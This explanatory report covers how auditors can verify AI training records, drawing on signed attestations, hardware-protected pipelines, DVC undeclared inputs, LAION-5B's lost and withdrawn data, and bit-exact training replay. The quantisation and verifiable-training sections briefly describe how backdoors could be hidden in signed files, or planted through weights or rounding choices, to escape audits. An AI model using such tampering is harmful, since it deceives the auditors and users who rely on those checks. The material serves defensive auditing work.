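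An auditor can rely less on the developer by asking other parties for signed statements. CoSAI allows anyone to add claims about a model as separate attestations. An evaluator with access to the March weights could run the 1,000 requests and sign the result together with the digests. This works well for test scores, because the evaluator sees the whole test, but poorly for training records, because an evaluator who arrives after training has only the developer's account of it. An outside party would have to operate the machines or monitor the run to sign a training record from its own knowledge.

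### Atlas: recording a pipeline from inside protected hardware

Intel's Atlas framework obtains the training record from the machines themselves. It runs each stage of a training pipeline in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a computer that can sign a statement of what code and data were loaded into it. This makes it harder for the company operating the machines to interfere with the run or falsify the record.

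A developer might use a two-stage pipeline to clean a dataset and then fine-tune a model on it. In the first stage, Atlas computes the digests of the raw and cleaned datasets, records the operations that turned one into the other, and signs this record with a key generated in the protected hardware. At the start of the second stage, it verifies the cleaned dataset and the base model. It then records the settings and the changes to the weights during fine-tuning, and signs a record for the finished model.

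The second record includes a digest of the first. If the developer later rewrote the first record to hide a dataset, it would no longer match that digest. To hide the mismatch, the developer would have to replace both records. Atlas guards against this by entering every record in a log that allows additions but no changes.

A verifier starts from the finished model. It checks the signatures and compares the model's digest with the expected value in the log. It then examines the hardware evidence that the right software ran, and follows the digests back through earlier stages as far as its own rules require. The verifier can do all of this without seeing the training data or the weights, which the developer may want to keep secret.

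Intel's researchers built a prototype with Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, and extended Sigstore's log software to store the records. They used the prototype to fine-tune BERT, a language model from 2018, and the BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. For the reranker, they tried two base models of about 2 billion parameters.

Recording added less than 8% to training time in every test, and most of the added time was spent generating the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, but saving earlier results and running checks in parallel cut it by up to half. The paper describes these measurements as preliminary.

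The tests reveal little about the overhead of recording a large commercial training run. Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and the GPU, but not work on the GPU itself, which the researchers plan to cover once hardware support improves. They also leave coordinating protected environments across many machines to future work. In the prototype, the same program creates and verifies the records, but an outside auditor would want to run the verifier separately.

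Even complete hardware coverage would leave gaps in the evidence. A developer could train a model on the test requests elsewhere, then bring it into Atlas as a base model. The records would identify that model by its digest but contain nothing about its earlier training. An auditor would also need the data itself to check whether a recorded dataset included the test requests.

In an October 2026 talk, Sun and Evans (2026), who work at Dell, presented a system that, like Atlas, combines these methods, joining existing tools for lineage, signatures and hardware attestation. They reported that it can detect unverified or out-of-order pipeline stages. They also said that AI models were still outside established frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto.

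### Repeating the work: the case of quantised models

An auditor can also test a record by repeating the work it describes and comparing digests. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied how well this works for quantisation. People who run open models on their own computers usually download a smaller, quantised version, often from someone other than the original developer. The developer's signature covers the original weights, so it can't be used to check the quantised file. Whoever made that file can sign it, but a dishonest party could just as easily sign a file with a backdoor.

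Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a file format for quantised models. None recorded enough about the software and machine used for quantisation. Of the 198, 148 lacked only this information, since the original weights and any calibration data (measurements that guide the rounding) were available.

They then tried to rebuild eight quantised files from four of the collections, all by the same publisher. Using only what the publisher disclosed, they reproduced one. On a standard x86 processor, two additional settings raised this to seven. One was the number format used for each part of the model. The other was whether the software rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds, which Donaghy and colleagues list among the differences between machines. On an Arm processor, five files matched. The file that didn't match on either processor came from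 an older version of the software, which adapts itself to the machine that builds it.

These settings are easy to record. In a test on one model, making the software round twice everywhere raised the standard measure of prediction error by 0.06%, which is within the noise. The calibration data are harder to reproduce. When Liu and Tsai recomputed them for one model from the same text, the values differed slightly, and 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the quantised file changed. A publisher therefore has to supply the actual calibration file and record its digest.

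The study also supports Donaghy and colleagues' objection to approximate checks. Liu and Tsai altered weights at random and found that changes to as many as 0.2% of them could pass for ordinary rounding differences. Their statistical tests also failed to detect a targeted change to one part of the model. An exact match rules out both kinds of tampering with the quantised file, but not every attack. Someone who controls the original weights can design them so that a harmful model appears only after honest quantisation, and the auditor's rebuild will then reproduce the harmful file exactly.

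### Who signs, and what public hubs record

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major hub to offer signed models. IBM signs its Granite models with the same software but calls the feature experimental. Google prototyped a more automatic approach on its own hub, Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the prototype, in which the hub signs each model during upload under the identity of the account that uploaded it. This takes almost no effort from developers, but the signature identifies the uploader, who may not have trained the model.

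Companies often do not check the signatures on the models they use. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers had begun to sign models in earnest, but that enforcing signature checks when a server downloads a model was still manual. Sigstore offers a tool that checks signatures automatically on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of machines, and Red Hat includes the tool in a commercial product. The tool checks only the workloads that the operator has labelled.

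Most models on public hubs have no training record to sign. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur et al., 2026) examined metadata collected in August 2025 from all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, the largest hub. Only 7.1% listed any training dataset, and 29.6% listed the model they were based on.

The 7.1% includes many models that nobody uses. The researchers also looked at models with at least one "like", together with the earlier models they came from. They could link 39,942 of these 152,246 models, about 26%, to a dataset, either directly or through an earlier model. The 26% is a better guide to what an auditor of a reasonably popular model will find.

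The same audit also found that 95.8% of 4,077 models with permissive licence labels came without the full licence text, but this figure concerns licences, not training lineage. The audit's 124,278 supply chains cannot show how often lineage is missing, because the researchers included only models they could connect to a dataset.

Where datasets were named, the names were often incomplete. Jewitt and colleagues found 12,514 different dataset references and could match only 10,193 of them to a dataset on Hugging Face. Even a correct name does not specify which version of the dataset was used.

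## Undeclared inputs in 714 public machine-learning pipelines

Readers can easily see when a model's page on Hugging Face names no training dataset, but an incomplete list of inputs is harder to notice. Developers often write these lists by hand, and a program may read a file that nobody thought to include. If that file later changes, the record stays the same, so an earlier test result appears to describe the new version.

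Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, measured how often this happens in projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool for running and recording machine-learning work. They examined 38,083 saved versions of 714 public pipelines, each a series of stages such as preparing data, training a model and evaluating it. The study is an October 2026 preprint by independent researchers, and no journal or conference appears to have reviewed it.

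### How DVC decides what to rerun

A DVC project describes its stages in `dvc.yaml`. Each entry contains the command to run and usually lists the files the stage reads, the settings it uses and the files it writes. After running a stage, DVC saves the digests of those files and the values of those settings in `dvc.lock`.

The next time someone runs the pipeline, DVC compares the current command, input files and settings with the saved ones. If they all match, it skips the stage and keeps the old output. If anything differs, it reruns the stage, then any later stage whose inputs have changed as a result. According to DVC's *Running pipelines*, the tool can also restore the output of an older run that had the same inputs. This saves a lot of computing, because a change such as a correction to the documentation doesn't trigger retraining.

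DVC checks only the listed inputs for changes. In *February ’21 Community Gems*, O'Brien (2021) answered a user whose stage ran `prepare.py`, a script that imported code from `module.py`. If the list includes only `prepare.py`, a change to `module.py` does not trigger a rerun, and DVC returns the previous result with a message that nothing has changed. DVC can run a command in any programming language and doesn't examine what the code does, so it advises developers to write code that reads only declared files.

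An undeclared file could explain the hypothetical dispute over refusal rates even if nobody lied. Suppose the developer's evaluation script imports a file of rules for deciding whether a reply counts as a refusal. In February an engineer tightens the rules so that partial answers no longer count. The rules file is not a declared input and the weights have not changed since January, so DVC skips the evaluation when the developer runs the pipeline in March. The developer publishes January's 96%. The auditor runs the March code on the same weights and gets 91%, although every digest in the developer's record is correct.

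### When an old result can stand for a new version

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla consider a company that requires certain checks before each release, such as tests of fairness and privacy. Each check produces a signed record of its result and the digests of its inputs. A program called the gate then decides whether the new version may go out. Under their rules, the gate can accept a record from an earlier version if six conditions hold:

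1. Someone authorised to run the check signed the record.
2. The company has not changed the check's declared inputs, authorised signers or maximum age for results.
3. The intended use, deployment setting and risk level are the same.
4. Every declared input has the same digest in the new version as in the record.
5. The record has not expired.
6. The result was a pass.

The gate must find a valid record for every check that the company's current policy requires.

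Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also prove when reusing records leads to the same release decision as rerunning every check. The proof requires D* ⊆ D, where D is the set of inputs declared for a check and D* is the set of every input that can change its result. If this holds and no declared input has changed, a fresh run would reach the same decision. The check must also be deterministic, or the company must apply the same statistical rule to old and new results. The statistical rule is the realistic option for tests of hosted language models, whose replies vary from run to run.

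If a relevant input is missing from D, the proof no longer applies. The gate cannot detect the omission because it compares only the inputs in D.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built the gate and tested it on nine invented releases that it should block. They compared it with two simpler designs. The first relies on the planner, the program that chooses which checks to rerun, and releases the model if all the chosen checks pass. The second requires a signed pass for every check, but does not verify who signed it or which version it describes.

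| Manipulation or fault | Gate that trusts the planner | Gate that checks signatures only | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness result comes from the old dataset | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Result comes from a different deployment | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Someone edits a failed privacy result after signing | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| Model team signs its own robustness result | Released | Released | Blocked |
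| Result has expired | Blocked | Released | Blocked |
| Policy changed before release | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| Team submits a high-risk system as low-risk | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Nobody ran a required check | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| An undeclared input to the fairness test changed | Released | Released | Released |

In the last case, the company had changed its definition of the groups of people that the fairness test compares. Nobody had listed that definition as an input, so the old result met all six conditions.

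The researchers chose the cases with the same threats in mind as when they designed the gate, so the score of eight out of nine does not estimate how often the gate would stop a real manipulation. They also assume that authorised signers protect their keys and report what they measured, which signing tools can't guarantee.

### What the replay found

To see how often real projects fail to declare inputs, the researchers searched for public code repositories that use DVC and found 3,524. They kept those with at least two stages, some Python code that their program could analyse and at least ten usable commits (saved versions of the project). After they removed copies, 714 remained. The median project had four stages and contributed 23 commits.

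For the main analysis, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla used a program to examine each commit without running the pipelines. The program worked out which stages DVC would have rerun, then read the code to find what each stage used. It started with the script named in the stage's command and followed its imports to other files in the project. It also included configuration files that the code mentioned by name, and it ignored changes to comments and formatting. They call it stale reuse when DVC would have kept a stage's old output although the code or configuration behind it had changed.

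DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage executions. Stale reuse occurred in 3.3% of commits (95% confidence interval, 2.4% to 4.5%). Of the 714 pipelines, 218 (31%) had at least one case.

The rate per commit is low partly because many commits cannot cause the problem. For example, 18% of them changed only documentation. Among commits that touched code, 8.9% led to stale reuse.

Incomplete lists were much more common than stale results. In the latest versions of the projects, 54% of the stages that ran Python code had at least one undeclared code file, and 6% did not even declare the script they ran. These omissions often do no harm, because the undeclared file rarely changes unless a declared one changes too. An auditor who finds an incomplete list therefore has reason to rerun the stage but can't yet conclude that its result is wrong.

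Of the evaluation results that DVC would have reused, 4.9% were stale, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. The researchers sorted stages by words such as "test" or "score" in their names and commands, so some may be in the wrong group.

A changed input does not always change the output. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 random cases of stale reuse by hand and found a real undeclared input in 36. The other four were errors by the analysis program. In 14 of the 36, they judged that the change would plausibly have altered the output. In one of these, a developer had rewritten the system prompt for the AI agents under test. Most of the other 22 involved harmless edits such as extra logging or unused functions.

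Together, these figures suggest that about 1.2% of commits reused a result that would probably have been different in a fresh run. This estimate is based on only 40 cases, so the sample is consistent with any share from about 0.7% to 1.7%.

The true rate of stale reuse could be higher, because reading code doesn't reveal every file a program will open. A program may, for instance, build a file's name while running or fetch data from elsewhere. The results may also not apply to commercial developers, who may keep better or worse lists of their inputs. Many public DVC projects are coursework or personal experiments, and only 22 of the 714 had been starred (bookmarked) by five or more GitHub users.

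### Finding the missing inputs automatically

Software can add imported code to a stage's list so that developers don't have to remember it. The researchers compared this remedy with DVC's ordinary rule and two rules that are more cautious. The last column also counts changes to environment files, which specify the software packages a project needs. Such a change could affect every stage, but reading the code doesn't show whether it does.

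| Rule | Stages rerun | Commits with stale code or configuration | Same, including environment files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared inputs only | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared inputs and imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Declared inputs, imported code and environment | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Declared inputs, but rerun everything if an undeclared code, configuration or environment file changes | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

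Adding imported code to the lists of declared inputs removes most of the measured stale reuse, with fewer than two extra stage executions in every hundred. The fall to 0.4% is partly built into the measurement, because the researchers used the same method of following imports both to repair the lists and to decide which results were stale. Any file that the method misses is absent from both, so 0.4% is a minimum for the stale reuse that remains. That 0.4% comes from configuration files, which the repair does not add.

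A company could also rerun a random sample of the skipped stages and compare the new outputs with the old ones. If it samples a fraction ρ of those stages at each release, an undeclared input that affects n releases goes undetected with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With 10% sampling and ten releases, that probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

In simulations based on the 714 projects, 10% sampling reduced stale reuse by at most 22% if developers declared each missing input as they found it, because new files kept introducing new omissions. Switching the whole project to automatic import tracking after the first discovery reduced stale reuse by up to 55%. An auditor who finds one unexplained difference therefore has reason to distrust the whole list of declared inputs.

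### Cook County's property valuations

The Cook County Assessor's Office estimates the value of homes in Chicago and its suburbs. The code for its residential model is public, and the office's *model-res-avm* (2023) describes how the model works. The model learns from past sales and estimates what every home would have sold for. A later stage evaluates the estimates against actual sale prices. According to the instructions, users run the pipeline with `dvc repro`, and each stage runs only if necessary.

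Until August 2024, the office's `dvc.yaml` listed the data and settings for each stage, but not the R scripts. On 24 January 2024, a developer changed one line of the evaluation script, replacing the function `pmin` with `pmax`. The commit was titled "Boot 0 or sub-0 values from ratio stats".

`pmin` returns the smaller of an estimate and 1, and `pmax` returns the larger. The developer wanted to raise estimates of zero or less to 1, which `pmax` does. The old line used `pmin`, which reduced every estimate above 1 to 1, so an estimate of $300,000 became $1.

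The line came just before the script calculated three measures of how fairly the model treats homeowners, all based on the ratio of a home's estimated value to its sale price. As the Cook County Assessor defines them, the coefficient of dispersion (COD) is the average percentage deviation from the median ratio. The price-related differential (PRD) is the mean ratio divided by the mean ratio weighted by sale price, and it shows whether the model treats cheap and expensive homes alike. The price-related bias (PRB) measures how the ratio varies with a home's value.

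The old line could badly distort these statistics. Suppose three homes sell for $200,000, $400,000 and $800,000, and the model estimates each price exactly. Every ratio is 1, so the COD is 0% and the PRD is 1. If the script first reduces every estimate to $1, the ratios become 1/200,000, 1/400,000 and 1/800,000. They deviate from the median by 100%, 0% and 50%, which gives a COD of 50%. The PRD rises to 1.36, well above the accepted range of 0.98 to 1.03 given in the Cook County Assessor's *Price-Related Differential (PRD)*, so the model would appear to overvalue cheap homes relative to expensive ones.

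The script was not a declared input, so correcting it did not cause DVC to repeat the evaluation. If someone had run `dvc repro` after correcting only the script, DVC would have kept the old statistics, and a gate that checked only declared inputs would have accepted them.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla do not report the office's statistics from before and after the correction, or show that the office published a wrong figure. The two final models for 2024 were run on 6 February and 17 March, both after the correction. The March run also used updated sales data, so DVC should have retrained the model and then evaluated it with the corrected script. Evaluation happens after the model estimates values, so the faulty line would not itself have changed any homeowner's assessment.

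The same mistake could have happened many other times. The replay found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before the August 2024 fix, including 50 cases in the evaluation stage. In that fix, the maintainers added each script to its stage's list of inputs, and the replay found no stale reuse in the next 141 commits.

The researchers present this as an independent check on their analysis. The maintainers' decision supports the researchers' view that the scripts belonged on the list. The later count of zero is weaker evidence. The analysis follows imports only in Python, so once the R scripts were on the list, it had little else in this pipeline to flag.

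Adding a forgotten input can also create a misleading record. DVC's *How to Add Dependencies or Outputs* explains that a developer who already has the outputs can update `dvc.lock` with `dvc commit`, without rerunning the stage. If the script has changed since it produced those outputs, the updated file will pair the new script with the old results. An auditor should ask whether the developer reran the stage after adding the input.

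### Running the flagged stages again

Rerunning the stage is the most direct way to find out whether a stale result is wrong. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried this on 40 cases, sampled from 124 that seemed suitable. They ran each stage twice on the version before the undeclared change and once on the version after it. If the two earlier runs agreed and the later one differed, the reused output was out of date.

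Only three of the 40 cases completed all three runs and had matching outputs from the earlier two. The later output was the same in two of these cases and differed in one, which came from a project to predict which customers would leave a company. A developer had added 13 features to a list in `params.yaml`, a file that the data-loading stage read but did not declare. The fresh run produced a different data table, whereas DVC would have kept the old one.

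In four cases, the two runs of the earlier version gave different outputs, so a different output from the later version would not have shown that the change had an effect. In another case, the stage ran before the change but failed after it, and DVC would have kept the old result.

The other 32 cases failed for various reasons:

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| The code raised some other error | 11 |
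| The required packages could not be installed | 6 |
| A file that no declared input provided was missing | 5 |
| A package that the project had not declared was missing | 5 |
| The code tried to use the network | 2 |
| The project's files could not be exported | 2 |
| The stage ran but wrote none of its declared outputs | 1 |

The ten cases with a missing file or package are further examples of incomplete lists. The test conditions may have caused some of the other failures. For safety, the researchers blocked network access while the code ran, and they stopped each run after three minutes. They also used one version of Python for every project, which may not have suited older code. Three successes in 40 is therefore not a fair estimate of how many projects their own developers could rerun.

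The sample was also easier than a typical audit in some ways. It excluded projects that needed a graphics processor. It included only stages whose original inputs were files in the repository, so it can't show how often a rerun fails because someone has withdrawn an input that the developer did record. With only three usable comparisons, it also can't confirm the manual review's estimate that about a third of stale results would change.

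An auditor with access to the developer's files can look for undeclared inputs by running each stage in an environment that contains only the inputs on its list. A stage that needs anything else will usually fail. Software can also record which files a program opens as it runs, and Mukhopadhyay and Nalla recommend building the list from these records and the imported code instead of writing it by hand. In Cook County's pipeline before August 2024, a run with only the declared files would have stopped immediately because the script itself was not declared.

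## Training data that can no longer be obtained: LAION-5B

An auditor may have a complete and correct list of a model's training data and still be unable to get the data. This happened with LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion captioned images that the non-profit LAION released in 2022. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the collection, each entry contains an image's web address, its caption and a few details such as its width and height. LAION never distributed the images themselves, so anyone who wanted to train a model on them had to download them from the websites that hosted them.

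*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives storage costs, privacy and copyright as the usual reasons for publishing web addresses instead of files. The images in LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes.

A digest of the list pins the list but not the images, because the owner of a website can replace or delete the picture at an address without changing the list. LAION published digests for the entries, but it computed them from the text of each address and caption, so they would still match if the picture changed. The images were in effect undeclared inputs, like the scripts in Cook County's pipeline.

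### How much a rebuild could recover

*Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that roughly 10% of the links were dead about a year after LAION assembled the list. If a tenth of the surviving links died every year, 5.22 billion of the 5.8 billion images would still be available after one year and 4.70 billion after two. A rebuild after two years would recover 81% of the set and miss about 1.1 billion images.

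Measurements on DataComp, a similar project that released its own lists of image addresses in April 2023, gave nearly the same result. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1% of about 372 million DataComp links still worked in April 2026. If links were lost at a constant rate over those three years, about 91% survived each year, or 83% after two years.

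Some of the missing images survive elsewhere. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) sampled failed links from CommonPool, DataComp's largest list, and found that 21.3% had records in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the same share applied to LAION-5B, the archive would raise recovery after two years from 81% to 85% at most. The images still missing are probably not a random selection, because people take down pictures that are private, unlawful or infringing, and auditors are especially likely to ask about those.

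A working link may also lead to a different file. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of documents from German academic websites, is released as an index without the documents. In August 2026 its makers tried to download a sample again from the original addresses. They could download 40% of the PDFs, but only 23% were identical to the archived files. Older PDFs were much less likely to be available, with 18% of those from February 2013 still online compared with 83% of those from June 2025.

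Carlini and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. They did not have the original files, so they compared numerical summaries of what the pictures show. Of 408 million images, 175 million differed from the original by April 2022 and 183 million by August. The threshold for a match was strict, so a picture that a website had only resized or cropped could count as different. The small rise from April to August suggests that many of the differences were harmless, since it would be odd for websites to replace 175 million pictures and then almost stop.

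Missing data can affect a retrained model. For *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024), researchers could download less than 90% of the DataComp images they needed, and their models came close to the published reference scores but did not match them. The missing images may not be the only cause of the difference. Reproducing exact weights for an audit is harder, because even one missing image changes the calculation.

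A rebuilt dataset of the right size may still have the wrong contents. *Theia* (2026) set out to collect exactly 100,000 images from Incidents1M, which is also a list of image addresses. Whenever a link failed permanently, the program replaced it with one of the remaining 1.7 million. Someone who runs the program a year later will also get 100,000 images, but probably not the same ones.

### Withdrawal and replacement

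In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B included many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material. He found them partly by comparing fingerprints of the images with those of known material. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links.

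LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 5.53 billion entries, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links that matched lists from Thiel and two child protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Center for Child Protection. Human Rights Watch had reported another 399 links that might expose private information about children, and LAION removed those it found in the dataset. It also filtered out tens of millions of entries that its software rated as likely unsafe.

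Re-LAION-5B can serve as a reference dataset for new models, but it can't replace the original in an audit of an older model, which may have been trained on any of the entries that LAION removed.

### What an auditor of the older models can check

According to Hong and colleagues, the developers of the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen disclosed training on subsets of LAION-5B. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes that developers of such models typically filter the full list before training. An auditor would therefore need the filter settings as well as the list and the images.

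The auditor can still check whether an address was on the list by searching a copy of the original. Every entry in Re-LAION-5B was also in the original, so the auditor can use it to confirm that an address was on the list, but an address missing from Re-LAION-5B may have been in the original too.

A model's outputs provide some evidence of what it trained on. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave Stable Diffusion and Imagen captions from the training data and got back nearly identical copies of training images. A close copy of a distinctive photograph is strong evidence that the model trained on it, but failure to produce a copy is only weak evidence that it did not, because a model does not memorise every image.

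Stable Diffusion's developers published its weights, so an auditor with a saved copy can also repeat any test of the model's behaviour. None of these checks can establish that a declared training set was complete, or that training on it produces the weights under audit.

### What content digests would have added

Carlini and colleagues recommend that maintainers publish a digest of each item's content alongside its address, so that anyone who downloads the item can tell whether it has changed. At 32 bytes each, 5.8 billion SHA-256 digests would fill about 186 gigabytes, roughly a thousandth of the space the images need.

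LAION computed digests of its images in early 2023, in response to that research. Stable Diffusion had appeared in 2022, so these digests cannot prove what its developers downloaded. LAION also used MD5, an older method that lets an attacker construct two different files with the same digest. CommonPool's makers included a digest of each image in the list they released.

During the safety review, the child protection organisations supplied about 16 million digests of known abuse images. LAION compared them with its own digests and removed the matching entries without opening any images. An auditor could use the same method to check whether particular files were in a training set, even after everyone had deleted the files.

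Exact matching misses altered copies, because resizing or re-encoding a picture changes its digest. LAION therefore claims too much when it describes its 2,236 matches as an upper bound on links to abuse material known to its partners. A perceptual hash, a fingerprint of a picture's appearance, tolerates small changes, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker can alter a picture while preserving its perceptual hash.

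An auditor can use a digest to check whether a file supplied by a photographer or another laboratory matches the lost original, but can't recover the original from the digest.

### Duties to delete

A developer could avoid these losses by keeping every file it trained on, but it may have to delete some of them. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded all of LAION-5B had child abuse material unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. Possessing such material is a crime in many countries, and keeping it for future audits is unlikely to be a defence.

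Data protection law creates another conflict. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a conditional right to have their personal data erased, including data that are already public. California also gives residents a right to deletion, but its law excludes much publicly available information. Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool and estimated that at least 136,000 of its images show people's CVs.

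People can rarely use these rights, because they first have to discover that a dataset includes their data. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B, one of its creators replied that the hosting website was responsible, since LAION did not host the images. A developer who had downloaded a copy of the images could not give that answer. An archive that is more useful to auditors therefore exposes its owner to more requests for erasure. The GDPR relaxes some duties for scientific research, subject to strict safeguards. This might help an archive but would not fully exempt it.

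Courts and settlements can also require deletion. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books from two online collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion, destroy the downloaded files and every copy made from them within 30 days after final judgment, and certify the deletion in writing to the authors' lawyers. Anthropic may keep copies it scanned itself.

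The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, which put the deadline for destroying the files at 19 August. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the court counted the destruction as a benefit to the authors. The agreement exempts files that Anthropic must preserve under an existing legal duty or court order, so some may lawfully remain after the deadline.

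Anthropic states in the agreement that no language model it has released commercially was trained on any part of either collection. Outsiders would have fewer ways to test that statement once the files were gone.

### Ways to keep some evidence

As a compromise, a custodian can hold the data in a restricted archive. LAION allows for copies in "safe vaults", whose owners can compare their holdings with Re-LAION-5B and delete everything missing from the new list. The comparison does not reveal which links led to abuse images, because the missing links also include tens of millions of harmless ones. But the owner has to delete the harmless ones too, so the cleaned vault no longer contains the full training set.

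Auditors also need access to what a custodian holds. *CountCLIP* (2024) describes an attempt to replicate research on teaching a model to count objects in pictures. At least 30 of the 540 test images had disappeared from the web. The original researchers still had the files, but company policy forbade sharing them. A custodian would need to agree in advance who may use the archive and for which tests. It could also run the auditor's software on its own machines, so that no images leave the archive.

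Copyright is less of an obstacle if maintainers choose images they are allowed to store. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset of public domain images whose maintainers keep copies of them. When they have to remove an image, they replace it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. This keeps the dataset stable enough for training, but each replacement creates a new version, so a model's lineage has to identify the version it used.

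If the developer must delete the data, it can sign a record of the deletion, though the record can't prove that no copy remains. An auditor would want the record to include the digests of the deleted files, the date and reason for deletion, and the names of any models trained on them. Anthropic's written certification is a simple example, but it goes to the authors' lawyers, and the agreement doesn't require a list of digests.

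If a developer keeps digests but not the data, it also matters which form of the data the digests cover. Developers usually extract and clean a book's text before training on it, so the training text has a different digest from the original file. To compare a deleted book with a training set, an auditor would need a digest of the extracted text, or a record that connects that text to the original file. Data protection law may also apply to digests, particularly if the developer keeps them beside captions that name people.

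An auditor can re-test saved weights without the training data, but weights can become unavailable for the same reasons as data. In August 2024, ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Runway had removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from public distribution. Thiel wanted developers to withdraw all "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. An auditor might need such a model to measure the harm it can do, and would then need a custodian with permission to keep it.

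Before deleting a dataset, a developer can let an outside evaluator search it for test questions or other disputed material. The evaluator can sign the result and the digests of the files searched. Later auditors could not repeat the search, but they would have a specific finding from someone who had seen the data.

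## Open-1B: a training run that outsiders can replay bit for bit

A few developers publish all the data they train a language model on, so auditors don't have to search for it. Donaghy and colleagues give OLMo, Pythia, Apertus and Marin as examples, each released with its weights, data and training recipe. Few prominent models are this open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source.

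Even open-data releases can have gaps. The OpenEuroLLM consortium released Prelude 9B in December 2026 with its weights, earlier checkpoints, code, logs and main training data (GeekRadar, *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record*, 2026). The consortium was still preparing the data from the final phase, and nobody could rebuild the finished model without it. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, writes that everything needed to reproduce Marin's Snowball model is public on GitHub and Discord. Lineage spread across those two services is harder to check than a signed list of digests.

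Even with a complete recipe, an auditor using different hardware will get a similar model but not an identical one, so rounding differences could hide the effect of an undeclared document.

### Copying the trainer's rounding decisions

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for two parties with different GPUs to get identical weights. Both parties compute with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Their 64-bit results usually differ only in the last few digits, so rounding removes most of the differences.

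Rounding fails to make the results match when the trainer's and auditor's GPUs produce values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose both round to whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU gets 2.4999 while the auditor's gets 2.5001. The trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3, and from then on their models diverge. To prevent this, the trainer logs which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way.

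However, the auditor must not copy every rounding direction. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both should get 2, the trainer by rounding down and the auditor by rounding up. An auditor who copied "down" would get 1. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when its result is far enough from the rounded value.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They trained an image model with 23 million parameters and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Every pair of GPUs produced identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

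The main drawback is the size of the log. For GPT-2 it was about 20 megabytes per training step, although the auditor used only about 20 of the logged decisions in each step. Each step covered 512 tokens, so the log took up about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a log for Open-1B's 400-billion-token training run would fill about 16 petabytes.

A dishonest trainer might also choose its rounding directions to steer the result. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because it would still have to use the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work. There is also no guarantee that the GPUs' errors will stay within the extra digits.

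### Verde: finding the first operation in dispute

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) make that last criticism in *Verde*. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company that develops systems for checking AI computations. In their scheme, a client pays two or more providers to run the same training job. If the results differ, a referee with little computing power works out which provider is wrong. The client is certain to get the correct result if at least one provider is honest.

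Suppose two providers disagree about the result of a run of 80,957 steps. The referee can find the error as follows:

1. Each provider sends digests of 20 checkpoints spread over the run, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
2. The providers rerun only the segment before that checkpoint and send 20 digests from within it. After at most four such rounds, the referee knows the first step on which they disagree.
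3. The providers rerun that step and send a digest for each operation in it, such as a matrix multiplication.
4. The referee finds the first operation that differs. If the providers agree on its inputs but not its output, the referee recomputes that operation alone.

The last calculation takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model. The providers have to repeat less than 6% of the training during the dispute. Using 100 checkpoints per round would reduce this to about 1%, but would require a few terabytes of storage for a model with 8 billion parameters.

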